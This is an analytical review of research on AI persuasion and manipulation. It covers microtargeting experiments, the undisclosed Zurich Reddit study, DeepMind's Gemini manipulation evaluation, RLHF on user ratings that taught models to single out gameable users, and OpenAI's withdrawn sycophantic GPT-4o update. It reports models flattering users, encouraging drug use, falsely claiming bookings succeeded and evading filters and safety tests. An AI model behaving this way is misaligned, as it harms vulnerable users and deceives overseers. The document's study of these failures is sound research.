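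Much of the conflict probably comes from what each team compared. In most of their studies, Matz and colleagues compared a message that suited the reader with one written for a different kind of person. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a tailored message with a good generic one, which is a harder test because a badly aimed message can persuade less than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared correctly personalised, wrongly personalised and generic appeals for donations. The wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worse than the generic ones, but the correctly personalised appeals beat the generic ones in only one of two studies. The choice of comparison can't be the whole explanation, because Matz and colleagues did compare personalised advertisements with generic ones in their last study, and they count the results as further support.

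The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message was. In one study, each participant saw a single version of each message and also said how much they would pay or donate. Participants rated matching messages as more effective, but any difference in the amounts they stated was too small to distinguish from chance. People may recognise that an advertisement suits them without wanting the product more.

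Researchers also disagree about which facts are worth tailoring to. In a response to Hackenburg and Margetts, Teeny and Matz argued that demographic details should not help if they don't matter to the reader, and that personality or moral values would work better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result did not rule out gains from personalisation, and said they expected other experiments to find some. The 2025 study partly addressed the objection by giving models the participants' own reasons, but not their personality scores.

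The most quoted figure in favour of AI microtargeting compares a model with a human, so it does not isolate the effect of tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, politics and similar details, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people. Isolating tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without those details. Salvi and colleagues first reported that difference as statistically significant, but in an *Author Correction* (September 2026) they replaced the result with one that was not (P = 0.07). The corrected estimate is still large, at 49 percent higher odds with the details, but the confidence interval runs from 3 percent lower to 128 percent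 higher. With only 150 debates in each group, the experiment was too small to determine whether tailoring helped.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes another case in which a missing comparison group made personalisation look more effective than it was. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion with personalised chatbots, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalisation, and found no significant difference.

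Tailoring can even make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to judge a budget for flood barriers in an invented city, after reading expert advice in favour of it. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. For some participants, it explained the arguments through their job, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. This made the chatbot less persuasive, as did a warm tone with praise and emojis. Combining the two recovered some of the lost persuasiveness, but was no more persuasive than the plain version. Announcing the tailoring may have made it seem gimmicky, so hidden tailoring could work differently.

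The strongest support for the doctrine comes from older research on printed health material. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies in which personalised leaflets and similar material changed behaviour more than general versions did. Some of that material drew on what readers were already doing about their health, which may help a writer tailor the text more than knowing readers' age or political party would. For example, a personalised leaflet can tell a smoker how to get through the third week after quitting, which a general leaflet might leave out.

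### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Paid volunteers may not argue as they would in ordinary life. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind can award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. According to The Decoder, the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

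The team used AI to guess users' age, race, gender, politics and location, and to write replies based on those guesses, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts also claimed false identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Human researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, as Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, so these identities passed a check meant to stop harmful or unethical content.

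Nobody on the forum had given informed consent. Pursuit adds that the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalised replies without seeking approval. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit sent formal legal demands to the researchers.

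Telling people exactly what an experiment is testing could change how they respond, so researchers can have a good scientific reason to withhold it. But they can withhold such details from volunteers and explain afterwards. The reason doesn't justify enrolling people without asking them and then inventing an assault survivor to persuade them.

The evidence is also hard to interpret, because the total of 137 deltas doesn't show how much the guesses about users helped, or whether they helped at all. Pursuit criticises the team for not controlling for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way the forum's reward system works. People who post there have asked others to change their minds, so they are probably easier to persuade than most. And a delta for a comment by a supposed assault survivor may reflect sympathy for false testimony.

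### Conversation and repeated contact

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2010 manual rates repeated face-to-face contact as the most effective technique. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues partly supports this. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the AI. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 2.94 points (41 percent) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52 percent) with GPT-4.5. About 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

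*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the study was much smaller and could easily have missed a 3-point difference. In the larger study, some of the conversation's advantage may come from the amount of text rather than the exchange, since a nine-minute conversation contains far more text than a 200-word message. A fairer test would compare the conversation with a message of the same length.

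None of these experiments tested face-to-face contact. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In a separate trial, people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave much more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had talked to canvassers. But the canvassers had to type to strangers, without the voice, expression and local standing that a soldier or village elder brings to a meeting. The results show that AI persuades better than skilled people in text chats, where it has the advantage of writing nearly 300 words in under a second.

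The manual emphasises *repeated* contact, but repetition also gives people time to discover that a source is unreliable. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to influence their answers. The persuaders argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers followed Claude 68 percent of the time and humans 60 percent. When Claude argued for wrong answers, accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 70 percent for people who took the quiz alone.

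Claude's lead over the humans began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. It shrank mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had confidently rejected one of its false answers followed its advice less often afterwards. This fits the military's concern with credibility, although it is unusually easy to tell in a quiz when someone is misleading you. A chatbot that gives bad advice about a pension might keep a user's trust for years.

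Repetition might also help a persuader by renewing an effect that fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2026 experiments after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers have not yet tested whether further conversations would maintain or increase the change.

### Choosing the audience

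For a campaign that wants to change as many opinions as possible, finding people who disagree looks far more valuable than adding personal details to its messages. In the 2025 study, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position, compared with 9.4 among all participants. Some of that difference arose because people who disagreed had more room to move, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

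The best audience depends on whether the objective is to change attitudes or to prompt an action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who did. A campaigner who chose an audience from the attitude results would therefore talk to non-supporters and collect fewer signatures. This is good evidence for the Army's rule that analysts must start again for each new behaviour.

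The same experiments limit what anyone can conclude from the 2025 study. The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither statistically significant). The prompt to use facts about the issue, which was the best at changing opinions, was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. Personalisation might also matter more for actions than for opinions. An appeal that takes account of someone's working hours could help them attend a meeting without changing their mind about its purpose.

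The doctrine's questions about whom to address, what they already think and what they could do remain useful for an AI threat model, but its assumption that persuasion depends on detailed research into the audience does not hold up well. A lack of personal data does not make a chatbot safe, since a model without any achieved nearly all of the measured effect on opinions. The small average gain from adding personal data, 0.43 points, does not show that such data is harmless. The right personal detail could still make a great difference to a few people, and the models in that study are now more than a year and a half old. Telling people about the targeting may not protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people pop-up warnings about political advertisements matched to their personality,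 and the matched advertisements kept a persuasive advantage.

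## Google DeepMind's manipulation study of 10,101 people

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much people's opinions change but not how the model changes them. A chatbot that persuades people with good evidence gets the same score as one that frightens them into agreeing. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, counted manipulative tactics as well as changes of mind. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, and they tested Google's own model, Gemini 3 Pro.

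The study therefore covers both propensity, meaning how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which includes changes in behaviour as well as belief. Akbulut and colleagues measure both because they hold that an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. Separating the two also has a practical purpose. Developers can estimate propensity from transcripts, but they have to recruit thousands of people to estimate efficacy, which they could avoid if propensity predicted it.

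### One-sided cards and one-sided chatbots

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, received a one-sided case, and then gave an opinion again. Chance decided how they received it:

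- **Cards.** Participants turned over six cards that favoured one side.
- **Goal only.** Participants chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The model had a covert goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy, and instructions not to deceive them or make things up.
- **Goal and tactics.** Participants chatted with Gemini in the same way, but its instructions also told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

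In the policy studies, British participants might consider tax breaks for private schools, while Indian participants might consider replacing farm subsidies with cash. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger but riskier than the other.

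Akbulut and colleagues then offered participants two chances to act on their final opinion:

| Domain | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group |
| Finance | Ask to discuss the portfolio with a financial adviser | Stake an extra bonus ($1 in the US) on the portfolio, which might double it or halve it |
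| Health | Ask to consult a health adviser about the supplement | Give up part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional. Participants had to stay in the browser window so that they could not look these up, and they received a debriefing afterward. Unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, they had agreed to take part in a study.

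Some of these commitments are weak evidence of manipulation. Someone who asks to see a financial adviser may be uneasy about what the chatbot said, and the adviser might well undo the chatbot's harmful influence. As defined, the finance measure also counts anyone who staked the bonus on their final portfolio, whether or not the model recommended that portfolio.

### Scoring a change of mind

The belief measures depend on where a person started. If people already leaned towards the model's side, or started at exactly 50, their belief counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance. Someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. If people leaned the other way, their belief counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. These yes-or-no scores lose a lot of information, since a move from 49 to 51 is a flip but a move from 5 to 45 is not.

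Akbulut and colleagues report each result as an odds ratio against the cards. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance studies, 316 people in the tactics group strengthened their belief and 328 did not. In the cards group, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is:

(316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) = 0.9634 ÷ 0.2025 = 4.76

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. The 95 percent confidence interval here runs from 3.65 to 6.21, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. Beliefs were strengthened in 49 percent of people with the chatbot and 17 percent with the cards. The first share is just under three times the second, although the odds ratio is nearly five, because odds ratios exaggerate such comparisons when the outcome is common.

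### Results by domain

The table gives the share of people with each outcome, followed by the odds ratio against the cards. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards, after correction for the number of tests.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39†) | 56% (1.46†) |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83†) | 49% (2.10†) |
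| Policy: petition | 34% | 39% (1.25†) | 40% (1.34†) |
| Policy: donation | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53†) | 49% (4.76†) |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05†) | 65% (3.44†) |
| Finance: adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: bonus staked | 52% | 60% (1.38†) | 62% (1.52†) |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73†) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42†) |
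| Health: adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: trial bought | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The chatbot looks most powerful in finance partly because the finance cards were so weak. In the tactics group, the share of people who strengthened their belief was 49 percent for finance, 56 percent for policy and 59 percent for health, the reverse of the order by odds ratio. For flipped beliefs, finance ranks first by both percentage and odds ratio.

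Contrary to expectation, people who talked to the goal-only model about health strengthened their beliefs less often than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest two explanations, and both may be true. First, the health cards were written as reviews from a focus group, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", and they moved people far more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards did. Second, participants found the goal-only model more repetitive on health and rated its knowledge there at 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues think safety training on medical topics may have kept the model close to its instructions, but nobody tested this by comparing the model with one that lacked the safeguards.

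Google DeepMind's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), reports that the AI was "least effective" on health topics but does not mention how effective the cards were. More than half of those in the tactics group who had preferred the other supplement switched to the one the model promoted, yet a reader of the summary could conclude that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

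The health results also show why the before-and-after count in the Army's 2003 manual needs a comparison like the cards group. The chatbot strengthened 59 percent of beliefs in the tactics group, and the cards strengthened 58 percent in theirs. An analyst who saw only the first figure might call the chatbot a success. Evaluators of the surrender leaflets had no such comparison group, let alone one chosen at random.

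The cards were also one-sided, however, so the odds ratios compare a biased chatbot with biased text. They do not show how much either one influenced people compared with no message. The comparison is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots add to the dangers of an ordinary misleading website, but estimating the total number of people a chatbot might mislead would require another group that received nothing. The chatbot groups probably also read more than the cards group, which could explain some of the difference in a technical subject like investing.

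### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in only five of 12. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make both kinds of commitment.

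These comparisons pool all three groups, including the people who only read cards. They show that Indian participants signed petitions more readily, but the same difference could exist among people who never used the chatbot. To show that the model had more influence in India, Akbulut and colleagues would have to compare its advantage over the cards in each country. Indian participants also considered different policies and funds. Testing in each country where a product is sold is still a sensible precaution, but these figures are weak evidence that manipulation works differently from place to place.

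### Frequent tactics and successful ones

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the policy studies for eight kinds of manipulative tactic, which they call cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies written under instructions to use them and in 8.8 percent of replies written without such instructions. Appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group and appeals to guilt were the most common.

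The 8.8 percent rate matters more for ordinary products. In doctrinal terms, someone set the supporting objective and the model chose its own line of persuasion, which sometimes included manipulation. At that rate, 100 users who each received five replies would get about 44 replies marked as manipulative in total. A retailer who told a chatbot to prevent cancellations could get some manipulative replies without asking for them.

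More than tripling the rate of cues made little difference to the policy results. The flip rate was 49 percent in the tactics group and 46 percent in the goal-only group. The gaps on the other three measures were smaller, and none of the four gaps was statistically significant. Across all three domains, the instruction to use tactics made a significant difference on three of 12 outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health.

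Akbulut and colleagues infer that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make a model more successful. That is right, but it doesn't mean the tactics are useless. The tactics group was at least slightly ahead of the goal-only group on all 12 outcomes, though this is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the same people contributed to several outcomes. The gap was large in health, where 55 percent of the tactics group flipped, compared with 41 percent of the goal-only group. The cause of that gap is unclear because nobody counted cues in the health studies. The instructions may have made the model livelier as well as more manipulative, and participants did rate it as more knowledgeable.

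People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No cue had a significant association with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and causation could run either way. For example, a model might use appeals to fear mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped. To find out, researchers would have to assign the cues at random, one at a time.

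The counts also depend on how well the judging model recognises manipulation. Its labels matched those of experts in 94.8 percent of clear cases, but matched those of human raters only 57.3 percent of the time on a harder set, full of borderline replies that an earlier version of the judge had marked. This is partly because people also disagree with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored 0.15 with the judge and slightly below 0 with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge identifies manipulation more consistently than laypeople do, but 0.15 is too low to support much confidence in either.

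The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is therefore more reliable than either figure. The same judge marked both groups, so a tendency to mark too many or too few replies should affect both. The judge is not precise enough to support a company limit of, say, 5 percent of replies.

### The eight cues beside the Army's list

Akbulut and colleagues chose these eight cues from their own earlier classification, together with outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The U.S. Army compiled its appeals and techniques as tools for its own soldiers, but the two lists overlap a good deal.

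| Cue in the DeepMind study | Closest entry in the 2003 manual | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Inevitability, which relies mostly on fear of death or harm | Close |
| Othering and maligning | In-group against out-group; name-calling; transference of blame | Close |
| Social conformity pressure | Bandwagon, especially "peer pressure" | Close |
| Doubt in one's environment | Insinuation, which raises suspicion of groups, individuals or ideas | Partial |
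| False promises | Self-interest, which plays to what people want | Partial; the appeal need not be false |
| False urgency or scarcity | Ultimatums by loudspeaker | Partial; the Army wants the threat to be real |
| Appeal to guilt | None by name; loyalty could be used this way | Weak |
| Doubt in one's own perception | None among the appeals and techniques | None |

The Army's lists have no counterpart to doubt in one's own perception. This category includes gaslighting, in which a speaker leads someone to distrust their own memory or judgement. A leaflet is a poor tool for this because it can't be tailored to what each reader remembers, whereas a chatbot's replies can, since the user has often just described those memories. A threat model built only from the Army's lists would omit a tactic that suits conversation particularly well.

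The partial matches differ in whether the claims must be true. The Army says that an inevitability appeal needs proof that the promised outcome will occur. If a loudspeaker team threatens artillery fire, the unit has to arrange for the fire to arrive as announced, because it needs people to believe its next message. A fraudster using a chatbot may need only one conversation with each victim, and so has less reason to keep the promises it makes.

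None of the study's eight cues covers the Army's appeals to authority, nostalgia, glittering generalities or "plain folks" manner, and flattery is missing from both lists. A model that overawed people with the names of famous professors could therefore have a low measured propensity for manipulation. The cues better cover the case of the software engineer described at the start, whom an agent hurried by citing a genuine deadline and the approval of two colleagues. The study defines false urgency to include pressure from any "limited timeframe", even a real one, and the colleagues' approval could count as conformity pressure.

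### Simulated people as stand-ins

Akbulut and colleagues also generated policy conversations in which a language model played the participant, an approach that costs little and exposes nobody to manipulation. They gave the simulated participants high or low knowledge of the subject and high or low resistance to advice. They added a version in which Gemini's only task was to help the participant decide.

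| Gemini's instructions | Replies with a cue, real participants | Replies with a cue, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Help the participant decide | Not tested | 1.9% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Covert goal and tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |

The low rate for the helpful version suggests that the judge does not flag manipulation indiscriminately. But the rates for the other two versions were more than twice as high as with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think that simulated participants behave differently in conversation and so draw out more of the tactics. Harsher instructions may also have contributed. The researchers note that they could push the model further when no real person would read its replies, but they do not say how much of the gap this explains.

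Simulated participants are a worse guide to efficacy. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested messages about the environment and single-use plastic on about 1,200 Americans, about 1,200 simulated copies of them, and another 1,200 invented characters. Both artificial groups changed their views markedly, while the real people barely changed theirs. The copies came closer to the real result than the invented characters did, but still overestimated the effect. Simulated participants also exaggerated in a task unrelated to persuasion. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), the simulated writers were more extreme and more consistent than real ones.

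A simulated audience can rate a weak persuader above stronger ones. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared five leading models with a script that only repeated, at every turn, that a statement was true or that it was false. Against an ordinary simulated person, the script came second out of six. In one conversation about internet censorship, it moved the simulated person by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5 moved them by less than 1. They did not try the script on real people, but it seems very unlikely that it would outdo four of the five models there.

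Moore and colleagues built a better simulated person by giving it a network of related beliefs and a rule for updating them. The script came last against this version. A language model rated its conversations about as humanlike as real ones (81 against 80), while the ordinary simulation scored 65. But the new version was only slightly better at matching what real people ended up believing, with an average error of 0.143 instead of 0.145. The real participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group's beliefs hardly changed, while the other's changed a lot early on and then partly reverted.

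Tests on simulated users can be biased even with random assignment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports that two simulated users with identical descriptions can take on different traits when they are placed in different conditions. If a description says only "a nurse aged 40", the language model has to fill in the rest, and it may simulate a more trusting nurse when the chatbot is pushy than when it is polite. The two groups then differ in more than the treatment, which random assignment is supposed to prevent. More detailed descriptions reduce the problem.

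The Army has similar doubts about its panels of prisoners, even though the prisoners once belonged to the target audience. Simulated users seem good enough to show AI developers which instructions make a model more manipulative, since the order of the rates was the same with real people. They should not be used to estimate how many people the model would persuade.

### How far the results reach

Akbulut and colleagues used small sums and invented products because risking participants' savings would have been unethical. It is unclear whether their results overstate or understate the danger. People may be more careless with a $1 bonus than with a pension, which would make the study overstate it. But the participants had no history with the chatbot, and a user who has relied on one for months might be much easier to influence. King likewise warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not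 necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

Many of the recorded changes may also have been harmless. Someone who comes to support high-speed rail after a chat has not obviously been harmed, and the model may have persuaded them with good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy." It counts every change of mind in the model's direction, whether or not manipulation caused it, so none of the odds ratios estimates how many people the model manipulated.

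The participants were paid workers from online platforms, who are used to following a researcher's instructions. They gave their final opinions straight after the conversation, so the study did not measure how long the changes lasted. It covers text but not voice or video, and leaves out companionship, romance and mental health, where people may be most vulnerable. It tests only one model. Another company's model, or a later version of Gemini, could be much more or less prone to manipulate, as the large difference in refusals between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro suggests.

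Google DeepMind has published its materials so that others can repeat the study. It also builds on the same methods when it tests new models for harmful manipulation, for which it has set a capability threshold. In both chatbot groups, a person had given the model its goal, so the study provides little evidence about models that become manipulative through training or pursue an aim nobody gave them.

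## Models trained on user approval that single out susceptible users

A model can become manipulative without anyone deciding what it should persuade people of. If a developer trains it to earn good ratings, and some users give good ratings to replies that harm them, the model can learn to recognise those users and treat them differently. This choice of target emerges from training, whereas an Army analyst makes it on a worksheet that others can read.

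### How ratings produce flattery

Developers usually include reinforcement learning in a model's post-training. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the replies receive scores, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from paid raters, other models, or users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. Companies like user ratings because they are free and show whether customers are satisfied.

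*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how training enlarges a bias in the scores. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. In the paper's formula, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

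Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 percent of its replies, and agreeing always scores one point more than correcting the user. With β = 1, the new share of agreeing replies is:

(0.2 × e) ÷ (0.2 × e + 0.8) = 0.54 ÷ 1.34 = 40 percent

With β = 2, the share rises to 65 percent. The share can rise only if the model already agrees some of the time, because a reply with no chance of appearing can't become more common.

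Training a model on ratings from its users is riskier than training it on ratings from paid strangers, because the model has more information it could use to manipulate users individually. It usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal their worries and opinions as they talk, and a chatbot with a memory may have notes on them from earlier conversations.

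### An early experiment with simulated users

The main evidence that training can produce targeting comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models in four simulated settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a problem such as gambling, drug use or theft, and wants permission to continue | Encourage the behaviour |
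| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they collected 160 conversations per setting, treated the ten best-rated as thumbs up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs down, and retrained the model on both. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

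Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the conditions were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

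### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The model also received notes on each user, describing gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

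Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, from a version trained with 10 percent gameable users, a fictional restaurant owner has been off methamphetamine for three days and can hardly stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small hit. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model encouraged him to find other ways of coping.

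A simple calculation shows why a developer could miss this. Suppose 98 of 100 users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other two rate honest advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages only the two gameable users | 8.02 |

Singling out the two users produces the highest average, but only by a tenth of a point. A developer who looked only at the average would see a slightly better product.

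The model learned to single out gameable users even without a description of their character. In one test, half of the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and learned it faster than when the notes described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another test, the notes and opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

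The colour test matters for a threat model because it separates a vulnerability from the cue that reveals it. Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to influence. The researchers had built the link between colour and ratings into the data, and the model learned it during training. A company that removed every mention of loneliness or gullibility from its users' profiles could still leave in a cue like this.

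### Remedies that helped, failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions described hiding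 errors from the user as deceptive.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the trained models' targeted behaviour. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model because the tests contained nothing that would trigger that behaviour. Evaluators would need to test with the kinds of users included in training, and often only the developer knows which kinds those were.

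### What later research adds

The effect of model size on exploitation depends on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on adapted versions of three of the four settings, with half of the users gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). In further tests, the researchers traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the model played a therapist and whether it had to infer the user's type from the style of a message. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear which pattern would hold for today's leading models.

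The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues picked the best conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply could be selected and influence the next version of the model. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what a model already says fairly often. They found that this preserves some of the protection that earlier safety training provided. In their experiments, most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful, though sycophancy scores did in the advice setting.

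Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing replies to keep training from making them more common. In the example above, the penalty would be one point and their share would stay at 20 percent. This would not reduce the sycophancy already in the model and, because it penalizes only agreement, would not stop the model from lying about a booking.

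Companies disagree about how far to trust users' ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, concludes that models should not be trained directly on predictions of users' approval. People tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. The developers now use them only as an extra score when ranking replies. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, argues that real feedback is harder to game than a model's estimate of it. In its tests, training on real feedback increased watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for the estimate. But these results don't show that real feedback is harder to game, because a system that exploited its viewers would also increase watch time.

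### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the changes arrived together, the account does not show how much the ratings contributed.

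OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases.

The Army prefers to pretest a leaflet on its intended audience rather than on a panel of experts. In OpenAI's case, the experts' doubts were the better guide, because users could accurately report that they liked the replies, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the replies were good for them.

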